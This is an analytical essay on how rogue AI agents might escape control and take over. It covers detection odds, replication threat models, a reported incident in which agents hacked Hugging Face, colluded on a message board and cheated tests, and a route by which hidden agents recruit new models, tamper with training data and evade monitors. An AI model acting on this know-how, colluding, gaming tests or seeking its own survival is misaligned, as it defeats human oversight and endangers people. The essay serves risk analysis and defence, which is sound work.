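Suppose a group of agents controls 1,000 machines and keeps doubling that number. Ten doublings would give it about a million machines. During each doubling, people discover the group and remove it completely with probability *d*. If *d* stays the same, the group completes all ten doublings with probability (1 − *d*)<sup>10</sup>.

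| Chance of discovery and removal at each doubling | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 30% | 3% |
| Rising evenly from 2% to 20% | 31% |

A rising risk is probably the most realistic of these patterns, because a larger group produces more traffic, uses more electricity and affects more people's accounts. In the last row, the group has a 73% chance of reaching 32,000 machines but only a 42% chance of growing from there to a million.

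Even if each group has poor odds, one of many might succeed. A hundred independent groups that each face a 30% risk of discovery at every doubling have about a 94% chance of producing at least one success. But the groups would not be independent, because defenders would learn from each discovery. If the groups start one after another, and each failure raises the risk at every doubling by one percentage point for all later groups, the chance that any of the hundred succeeds falls to about 18%.

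Defenders do seem to respond this way. 80,000 Hours reports that after the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI quarantined the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and put its largest planned training run on hold. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a single fix might stop all of them. But their similarity could help the agents, since a weakness that lets one copy through will probably let through the rest.

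The calculation may overestimate the defenders because it assumes that discovery ends the group. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel quotes Hugging Face's finding that the July agents had built a "self-respawning fleet" across 11 of its machines. Deleting the agents' programs one by one would not have stopped them, and the company had to wipe and rebuild a core cluster. If only half of all discoveries lead to complete removal, a 10% chance of discovery becomes a 5% chance of removal, and the group's chances rise from 35% to 60%.

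### How awareness of people changes the odds

In this calculation, awareness of people lowers *d*. An agent that knows who checks the cloud bill, which alerts the security team ignores, and how fast the team responds to the others can grow where nobody is monitoring.

The benefit of awareness depends on how good the defenders are. If awareness halves the risk of failure at each doubling, from 30% to 15%, the chance of completing all ten doublings rises from 3% to 20%. If it halves the risk from 1% to 0.5%, the chance rises only from 90% to 95%. Against careless defenders, an agent that ignores people does almost as well as one that understands them. Whether local awareness is enough therefore depends partly on how closely people are watching.

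The agents that took over an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July did not monitor the company's security staff. Cotra says the agents seem to have been very "loud" just after they gained administrator access, and that this alerted the staff. She thinks they could have agreed to send fewer requests, since the earlier agents had organised queues at Hugging Face to avoid getting in each other's way. They had the means to lower *d* but apparently no reason to think of doing so.

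An agent also needs more awareness as it gains resources. A group that occupies 1,000 machines in one company mainly has to predict one security team. A group with a million machines has probably spread to many companies and countries, and its opponents could include cloud providers, banks, police forces and intelligence agencies. If the group's model of the world doesn't grow, each doubling adds opponents it doesn't understand, and *d* rises. Agents with only local awareness can therefore start to gain power, but they will have trouble reaching global power unless something else keeps the risk low.

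### Replication outside a developer's control

In July 2023 METR, then known as ARC Evals, proposed a threat model for this kind of growth, called "autonomous replication and adaptation". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) recounts that METR wanted to know whether an AI agent could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems in the outside world. For example, the agent might earn money through freelance work or cybercrime and spend it on computing power. METR explicitly did not require the agent to be able to steal its own weights or escape its developer.

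METR returned to the subject in 2024 with its "rogue replication" threat model. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which cites METR's work from that year, argues that monitoring access to a model or shutting down servers would be ineffective if the model could reliably replicate itself. This seems too strong, because shutting down servers would still slow the copies' growth, and every remaining server would have an owner who might notice what it was doing.

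Some of the early barriers have weakened. In 2025 *The AI Risk Spectrum* estimated that autonomous replication required the ability to complete tasks that take people weeks. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people about two hours and 17 minutes. By 2026, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents were finishing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. An agent can easily check whether a program runs, but it would have more trouble finding out whether the police had started to investigate it.

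Copying is also possible in simple settings. In the 2025 self-replication experiments, an AI system transferred the full weights of a model stored on its own computer, and the copy could survive on a local network without an outside connection. The most advanced models are harder to copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) points out that a rogue frontier system would have to steal or recreate its weights, and might then need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware. A million hijacked office computers might therefore be of little use to it. Cotra suggests that rogue agents could get around this by running a freely available model on outside machines and instructing it to help them, though that model would usually be less capable than the agents themselves.

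METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to each company's most capable internal models. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. A rogue deployment is a set of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR found the agents much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries than at engineering. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

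These limits exist partly because the agents wrote out their reasoning. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR says the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Defenders who read an agent's reasoning can keep *d* high even against an agent that understands them well. This protection would disappear if agents learned to plan without writing their plans down, or if nobody read what they wrote.

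### Cotra's route through an AI company

An AI company already has vast computing power and keeps buying more, so agents inside it would not have to steal a million machines one network at a time. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, which introduced the term "rogue deployment", proposes classifying AI catastrophes by whether they involve one. Cotra thinks the route most likely to lead to takeover starts with a rogue deployment inside the company.

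Local gains could begin to grow into global power when agents get past an ordinary obstacle. The July agents could not start new agents, but Cotra thinks that if one of them had found an easy way to do so, it would probably have posted it on the message board. The group might then have started agents without human involvement, turned off their monitoring, and told them to find ways to help the first agents cheat.

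Such a group might have 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 agents, using too small a share of computing power for anyone to notice. AI companies produce new models every few weeks. The rogue agents could contact each new model and tell it how to join, or tamper with its training data to make it more loyal to them. The newer models would be better at hiding the group and disabling security tools. They could also mislead the AI agents that staff use to investigate incidents, and staff might mistake the resulting errors for ordinary sloppiness.

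Meanwhile, the company would hand more and more of its research to AI systems, until the group controlled the company's operations and the development of its future models. By then, governments and militaries might depend on those models, which would give the group a way to seize physical power.

In this scenario, the founders gain a foothold, and newer models later add the understanding the founders lacked. The founders need to understand one organisation well enough to stay hidden for a few weeks. A member of the group must still understand generals and ministers before the last step, but it could be a model that didn't exist when the group began.

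Cotra said the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her as meaning a takeover that goes through the AI company first. She was estimating how far the incident went from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier toward such a takeover, not how likely a takeover is. She was thinking mainly of how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious they were and how much they deceived.

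Her forecast is also narrower than some readers assumed, because it covers only what agents could do. In late August 2026 she wrote that frontier agents would likely be able to set up a covert, lasting rogue deployment within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. She did not say that agents would do this or that takeover would follow within that time. On the podcast she made an exception for "a dramatic improvement in the security posture" of the companies.

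Patel argues that the capability may already exist. In a passage that Platformer quotes, he writes that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up lasting rogue deployments inside OpenAI, or copied their own weights out, after 12 July. He doubts that they did, because "we'd see the fires from space by now". This is weak reassurance, since a successful covert deployment would avoid causing visible damage. The noisy behaviour of the 19 July agents is better evidence against a covert deployment, at least by those agents.

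The route depends on newer models joining the group, and there is some evidence that they might. The agents of 19 July, which ran on a different model, reused the keys that the earlier agents had left. Cotra reads OpenAI's account as showing that they also finished one of the first group's projects by getting the test system to load altered targets. However, these agents were also taking hacking tests, so they had an obvious use for the earlier agents' methods. A new model that the company had assigned to write documentation would have much less reason to help other agents cheat on those tests.

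A single new recruit could also expose the group. If each newly contacted agent had an independent 1% chance of reporting the approach to a human, a group that contacted 100 agents would have a 63% chance of exposure. The July agents evidently had a much lower rate, since none of the roughly 1,200 on the message board is known to have alerted anyone. But nearly all of them had similar training. Patel suggests that an independently trained model might be more likely to report a conspiracy, which would be a reason for companies to have another developer's models monitor their own.

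The group's purpose would have to change too. Its original members want to pass a test, and once they have passed or their runs have ended, a deployment that exists to help them would have no more work. Cotra expects it to evolve towards preserving itself and bringing in smarter models. That could happen because "find ways to help us cheat" has no end date and groups that keep recruiting will outlast groups that don't. But this is the most speculative step in the route, because the July agents pursued their test to the end and nobody has observed a group of agents replace such a goal with survival.

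Speed could matter as much as stealth. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance each week of finding and removing the group. If the group doubles every week, it has a 60% chance of completing ten doublings, but only a 13% chance if each doubling takes four weeks. Cotra agrees that slower AI progress would give people more chances to notice a rogue deployment, but she is not confident that this would be enough, because newer models could keep improving the group's concealment while it waited.

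### How much power would be enough

Bostrom calls the end of such a process a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages large enough for an AI system to achieve complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also suggests that domination may be much harder than destruction, because a ruler may need to be safe from every existing and future attack.

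A catastrophe doesn't require that much. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) defines a "major strategic advantage" as one sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, such as serious worldwide damage with ten million or more deaths. This lies between the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise and the permanent disempowerment in the fifth. Sotala warns that such a catastrophe could still contribute to an existential one by weakening institutions, leaving people less able to contain the next AI system that got out of control.

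An AI system may need little growth or understanding of politics to gain a major advantage. Sotala lists biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation as abilities that could provide one, and only social manipulation depends mainly on understanding people. An agent that controlled a nuclear arsenal could be far more dangerous than one that controlled a million office computers, and it could start a world war with only ordinary human intelligence.

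The lower threshold also affects when an agent might act. Sotala describes AI systems that turn against people despite poor odds, because each expects a rival system to act first and leave it with even worse odds. These systems would do great damage before people contained them. To reason this way, an agent needs a rough model of its rivals and its own chances, but it needn't know how to govern anything afterwards. A lower threshold makes catastrophe easier but doesn't give an agent a motive to cause one, so an agent that only wants to pass a test still has no reason to start a war.

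### What agents cannot take online

Most of the world's power lies outside computers, in things such as armies, factories, farmland and courts, which are controlled by people who can defend them by force. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries after a thousandfold increase in its output. He thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to begin taking the world's resources without serious consequences.

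Christiano also described an exception. If one resource suddenly became much more valuable, a company that held it could go from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90%, about thirteen doublings, without stealing anything. He gave the capacity for AI research as an example and thought such a jump was not too likely, especially if people saw it coming. Cotra's route relies on something similar, with rogue agents already inside a company when its research becomes enormously valuable. They would benefit from the change only if they controlled the company by then, because a hidden group using a thousandth of its computers would not own the rest.

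Human allies could provide what AI agents lack offline. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked as a forecaster at OpenAI, compared an AI takeover to the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men relied on large numbers of local allies. An AI system might similarly advise one side in a war between human factions and end up in charge. The comparison supports his point that a small force can win, but it also suggests how much the winner has to understand, since an agent can't exploit a quarrel between two governments if its world model includes neither.

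Steady growth is also harder than the doubling calculation implies, because gains above some threshold can provoke a stronger response. A bank may write off a $50 fraud but call the police about a $5 million one, and an agent that models only the payment system will not know at what amount the bank's response changes. Governments could set such thresholds for AI. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, members of both parties have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would let US officials order companies to shut down models that endanger human life or the economy. But a threshold works only if somebody notices that the agents have crossed it, and the group in Cotra's route might go unnoticed because it would grow inside a company whose use of computing power was already rising.

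Computers also depend on people, who could stop supplying electricity, replacing failed parts and making new chips. Cotra expects AI systems to gain physical power later, as countries adopt AI strategists, drone armies and robots to stay competitive, and Patel thinks widely deployed robots might not arrive until the late 2030s or 2040s. Until then, agents that seized a data centre would still need the people they took it from to keep it running.

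People might nevertheless keep the machines running, because they didn't know about the agents or depended on the machines too much to switch them off. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee that if companies automated AI research, they would have swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. Humans would resemble a board of directors that relied on AI-generated explanations of what the company was doing. The board could still cut the power, but doing so would close its own business, and most of what it knew about the danger would come from the systems it was considering shutting down. An agent with only local awareness would benefit from the directors' reluctance without having planned for it, and would get no warning when they changed their minds.

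## What an AI system would have to understand to overcome human opposition

Human opposition is the capacity of people and institutions to detect, resist and reverse an AI system's gains. These people and institutions include investigators, power companies, soldiers, foreign governments and workers who might refuse to help, as well as a company's own security team.

### Bostrom's phases of takeover

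In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom lists six abilities that could make an AI system extremely powerful if it far exceeded people in them. Five are improving its own intelligence, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The other is strategizing, which covers planning, forecasting and setting priorities. Bostrom thinks strategizing would let a system achieve distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents. This ability amounts to global strategic awareness and great skill in using it.

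Bostrom then imagines a takeover in four phases. First, researchers build an AI system that still needs their help to improve. The system then becomes better at AI design than they are, improves itself and acquires the other abilities. Next, it prepares in secret by making a long-term plan, hiding what it can do and gathering resources. Finally, it is strong enough to act openly, and might begin with a strike that removes people's ability to resist.

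In this account, the system learns to strategize before it meets serious opposition. An agent that skipped self-improvement would start its secret preparations with whatever understanding it already had. It would also have to judge when to stop hiding. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* suggests that sophisticated systems might show "strategic patience" instead of causing trouble immediately. Acting too early exposes a system to opponents who can still defeat it, while waiting too long risks discovery or replacement by a newer model.

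### Noticing an attack and finding out who is responsible

To stay hidden, an AI system has to predict which traces people will notice. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's monitoring was tested against 40 simulated attacks over ten trials, it caught eight every time and never caught half of them. It caught the other 12 in some trials but not in others. An agent that tried one of these 12 once and wasn't caught could easily conclude that the method was safe.

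Once people notice an attack, they have to decide who did it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation that studies security policy. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's national security advisers. In the scenario, the advisers first learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and have spread around the world.

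The players' preferred response depended on who they thought had launched the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further Chinese moves, for example against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI system, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They didn't think the United States could deter China and get its help at the same time.

To benefit from people blaming another country for its actions, an AI system would have to predict what that country and its accuser would do next, because a war between them could destroy the power stations and data centres on which the system runs. The players also identified measures they would take regardless of who was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised, so the system could lose its computers even if it had misled everyone about its identity.

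### Computers, electricity and supplies

Companies can turn off individual servers, but Axios points out that a powerful AI system may run on many of them, with no single plug to pull. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers the extreme case of a system that has spread worldwide and threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government. The paper, also from RAND, examines three measures that the United States might conceivably take quickly and alone:

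- **Electromagnetic pulses.** Nuclear explosions at high altitude could damage electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 of them, buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike.
- **Shutting down the internet.** This would make it harder for copies of the system to coordinate, but the internet has many redundant routes and few central points of control. Disabling the service that translates website names into numerical addresses would stop most lookups after about a day, though a capable AI system might use the numerical addresses directly.
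- **Specialised AI programs.** These could hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. They remain speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution. The paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, but suggests that these would probably be better when people know where the targets are.

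All of these measures would also harm people, so an AI system would have to predict how much harm people would accept to stop it. If the system can run in only one data centre and wrongly expects a company to be too reluctant to close it, the plan fails.

Cutting off supplies works more slowly. An AI system would have to know which makers of chips and spare parts would keep supplying it, and what each would do if told to stop by a government. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that run only with a valid licence. A system that seized a warehouse of such chips might be unable to run them without the licences.

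### Force, rival governments and public refusal

An AI system that seized a data centre would have to predict when the police would hand the matter to the army and what the army would be willing to destroy. Published doctrine is a limited guide because governments keep some plans secret and officers improvise. If the system prepared for a court order and the army bombed the building, it might lose everything there before it could adjust. Robots could eventually give AI systems physical force, although they would still need charging and repair. RAND warns in a paper on robotics that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

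Rivalry between governments could protect an AI system, since a country might shelter it to gain an advantage. But the system would have to predict how long the rivalry would outweigh the governments' shared fear of it, and a single phone call between their leaders could end that protection. The RAND players went from considering a confrontation with China to wanting its cooperation as soon as they believed the attacker was an AI system.

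The public can also resist without government instructions. In two of the four runs, players discussed how people would react, including what they might do on their own against the AI threat. Technicians could stop going to work, customers could unplug devices, and bank clerks could refuse transfers they would have approved a week earlier. An AI system that depends on thousands of people has to predict when they will stop cooperating. Knowing each person well may not be enough to predict this, because one refusal may encourage others.

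These forms of opposition are not always strong. Smith and colleagues report that many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread that far. The players also thought the government was poorly able to shut down vehicles, robots and infrastructure. When people are badly prepared, an AI system can make more mistakes about them without being stopped.

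### Opponents who respond

Unlike a server with a steady failure rate, people change their behaviour in response to what an agent has done and what they expect it to do next. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) describes OpenAI's agents as roaming the internet unchecked for four days in July. By September, according to Axios, OpenAI required its staff to pause suspicious activity unless they could identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI said its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. An agent that still relied on July's response times in September could have misjudged by days how quickly people would respond.

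Even a perfect model of an opponent cannot predict choices the opponent makes at random. Suppose an AI system can hide in any one of five data centres and move every night, while investigators draw lots each evening to choose which one to search. However well the system understands the investigators, they have a 20% chance of finding it each night and an 89% chance of finding it within ten nights. It could do better only by learning the result of the draw, perhaps by reading their messages. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* recommends secure communications for a similar reason, to preserve the "fog of war".

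A takeover attempt also offers little chance to learn from failure. AlphaGo could lose a practice game and start another, but people who defeat an AI system may delete it and will probably prepare for the next one. The system could study history, practise persuasion on a small scale or simulate a crisis, but its simulations would contain the same mistakes as its world model, and nobody has records of how governments respond to an AI takeover.

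Suppose a plan depends on six predictions, one for each kind of opposition, and fails if any of them is wrong. If the system has a 90% chance of getting each one right and the errors are independent, the plan has a 53% chance of success. At 70% each, the chance falls to 12%. Real errors would often be correlated, and a plan could still succeed despite many of them. What Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage would help largely because it would let a system win even if it was wrong about people.

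### RAND's study of extinction

Earlier in 2025, RAND had asked whether AI could kill everyone, a harder question than whether it could take control. The study did not consider whether AI would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample.

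The RAND team examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They thought some people would probably survive even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. They could not rule out extinction from pathogens, although AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They considered geoengineering with very powerful greenhouse gases a true extinction threat and a possible counterexample to their hypothesis. But The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report as calling it "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in this. Despite the article's title, the team analysed the scenarios and did not play them out as a game.

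The study concluded that AI would need all of the following to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Persuasion and concealment depend most directly on understanding people. Control over physical systems may depend on it too, because people guard those systems. An AI system that sought only to rule would not need to reach every isolated village, and might have good reason to keep maintenance workers alive. So the study's finding that extinction would be very hard doesn't show that disempowerment would be as hard.

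Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that after humanity had lost control, an AI system would have no reason to hurry. It could order some people to make weapons or turn on others, and could try another method if one failed. If this is right, most of the difficulty is in overcoming human opposition in the first place.

### The conquistadors

*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* suggests that overcoming human opposition might be easier than it looks. Kokotajlo argues that a conqueror can start out far weaker than the rest of the world combined and use the allies gained in one victory to win the next. He describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". He cites Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized ports around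 the Indian Ocean in the early 1500s.

The Spanish forces were tiny. According to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. For the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his force.

Historians object that this was hardly a victory for a small force. The archaeologist David Carballo argues in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest of Mexico would have been impossible without native allies. The people of Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades, provided warriors, food, shelter and knowledge of the land and local warfare. Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards were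 important but secondary.

This objection modifies the lesson but does not refute it, since Kokotajlo also emphasises alliances. Cortés could manage with partial knowledge because his translator and allies knew much of what he did not. An AI system might similarly rely on human supporters to understand politics, but it would still need to know whose advice to trust.

The allies' misunderstandings helped the Spaniards too. Carballo explains that states in central Mexico usually taxed the neighbours they dominated without governing them directly, so the Tlaxcaltecs did not expect the direct rule that Spain later imposed. An AI system with a mediocre understanding of people might succeed if its allies understood it even less well. People who have read about Cortés may be more suspicious, but they have still made bad alliances.

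Another objection is that disease may explain Spanish success in Mexico, where smallpox killed many people on all sides and caused chaos. Disease cannot explain Afonso's success in the Indian Ocean, but *Myths of military revolution* argues that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by winning local support and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-Western states. If so, his success is a poor model for an AI system that nobody can resist.

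Looking only at the conquistadors who succeeded also makes their plans seem wiser than they were. Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Cortés and Pizarro nearly died too. Kokotajlo has suggested that the Spaniards had an advantage because they had far more experience than the Inca of meeting unfamiliar peoples. But in a first AI takeover attempt, neither side would have experience of such an attempt.

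### Barak and Edelman on long-range strategy

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that superhuman strategic ability would be very useful. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), they imagine a contest between AI systems with long-term goals and people assisted by AI systems with short-term goals. The people would have superhuman help with writing code, designing equipment and other tasks whose results they can soon check. The long-term systems would be better only at planning far ahead, and Barak and Edelman argue that the world is too unpredictable for this to help much.

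Errors in political forecasts may compound as they do in weather forecasts. Suppose the error doubles every month. A system that starts with one-thousandth of the error can forecast only about ten months further ahead, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Another thousandfold improvement gains another ten months. Barak and Edelman also observe that the people who run companies and countries are rarely those with the greatest intellectual ability, though we might expect them to be if long-range strategy heavily rewarded that ability.

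One reply is that a takeover doesn't require a detailed forecast. An agent can gather money and allies that would be useful in many possible futures, then exploit whatever happens. Cortés didn't need to predict the smallpox epidemic. However, such improvisation depends on short-term skill, which people's own AI systems could also provide, and much of Barak and Edelman's argument therefore still applies.

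A stronger reply is that those AI systems might not be on our side. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes the hope that aligned AI systems would fight as hard for control as rogue ones, so that the outcome would depend on how many there were of each. But OpenAI's July agents had short tasks too, and many joined the attack on Hugging Face instead of alerting a human. If people's assistants behaved like that, many of them would be working against humans in the contest Barak and Edelman describe.

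Unpredictability also harms the defenders, who have to decide which warnings to take seriously. It does the most harm to a plan that needs many things to go right over several years. A takeover completed within days would give errors much less time to grow, but the system would need to have the resources for it already.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as its ability to change its environment. A system could excel at military strategy and still have no power if it can only send text to an officer who may ignore it. They argue that developers and users can keep making AI more capable without giving it power to match. They recommend familiar methods, such as limiting systems' permissions, auditing them and building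 in ways to stop them. They also expect companies to demand evidence of reliability before trusting AI with anything important.

Arguments about takeover often overlook this distinction and mistakenly assume that a good enough plan would succeed. An AI system that understood every government perfectly would still need some way to influence them. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not become much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Their case would weaken if it did either.

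An AI system can use its capabilities to gain power without anyone's permission, however, as the July agents did when they hacked their way to more access. Limits on permissions work only if the agents aren't skilled enough to break the software enforcing them, and Anthropic's monitoring missed half of the simulated attacks in every trial. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that gives a more optimistic view of protecting critical infrastructure, even against a superintelligent attacker.

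Competition can also lead people to hand power to an AI system, particularly one with a record of good behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor see such a record as a reason for trust, but a system with global awareness could behave well to earn that trust. A system with only local awareness might earn the same trust by doing its job, and so gain control of a power grid without having to overcome any opposition.

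## How well current AI systems predict people and institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not become much better than trained people at forecasting political events. AI systems were then well behind the best human forecasters. By late 2026 they had roughly caught up, but the prediction still holds because they were not much better.

### Forecasting contests

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems give probabilities for real events. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that this was the first time an AI had won. A year earlier, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a simple bot that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished 37th out of 551. Individual rankings depend partly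 on luck. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the standings from 20 August, when a bot was first but people were second and third.

Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The bots could not see the professionals' answers. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Metaculus used the questions the professionals didn't answer to pick the ten best bots, then combined those bots' forecasts into one, usually by taking the median. It combined the professionals' forecasts in the same way.

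On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals compares the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. If the bots gave 60% and the professionals 80%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.8), or about −29. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

| Round | Bot team's average score |
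|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On yes-or-no questions, an average of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, so a gap at least that large would be very common if the teams were equally good. This does not prove that they are equally good, and the spring results, for example, were compatible with a true score anywhere from −4.87 to 2.37. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

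These contests measure prediction, which is one part of global awareness, and they cover much of the world, including elections, geopolitics and the economy. But Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the questions are short-term. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, so it has an interest in how bots compare with them. Still, a bot that predicts the next three months well might do badly on a plan that takes three years.

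Metaculus told its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible advice for predicting whether a company will file a document by March. It would be much less useful to an AI system that was trying to overturn the status quo and needed to predict how people would respond.

Another comparison comes from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. But on some questions, entrants see the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The copier line*, a critique of the test, found that 442 of 527 entrants scored worse than the price they had seen and that none demonstrably beat it. An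 entrant could therefore do well by copying the price, without modelling anyone. A system planning a takeover would have no market price to copy when predicting how a defence ministry would respond.

### Predicting the results of an action

Carlsmith's two questions about strategic awareness are conditional: they concern what would happen if the agent did or had something, while most forecasting questions concern only what will happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought that AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

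A correct conditional forecast can still mislead an agent about what its own action would cause. An agent might want to know whether asking a regulator for a meeting would lead to an investigation. In its records, the regulator investigated 34% of the companies that asked for a meeting and only 3% of the others. But two-thirds of the companies that asked were already in trouble, compared with about 2% of those that did not. The regulator investigates half of all troubled companies and 2% of healthy ones, whether or not they ask for a meeting. An agent that relied on the 34% and 3% figures would avoid asking, even though asking would not add to its risk.

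Causal forecasts are hard to test because history can't be rerun. The institute therefore uses Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to find the decision's true effect, which they then compare with an AI system's forecast. Alexander argues that the real world is harder to forecast than Freeciv, but that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting might be similar in both.

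Alexander also writes that skilled forecasters underestimate the speed of AI progress every year. One example is from the summer of 2026, when top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. Some experts doubt that AI progress is a special case. If it is, these forecasting failures matter here because an AI takeover would happen during the same rapid change.

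### Simulated nuclear crises

In a conflict, an agent has to predict opponents who are also trying to predict it, whereas a forecaster can treat events as unaffected by the forecast. Payne (2026) tested this kind of prediction in *AI Arms and Influence* by having three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, against one another and against copies of themselves.

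On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next action. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne rated them from −95 to 1,000, with nuclear signalling starting at 125 and the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450. The models saw only written descriptions of the actions, not the ratings.

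| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average forecast error | Average error when it expected too little aggression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 85 | 172 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 97 | 135 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 149 | 179 |

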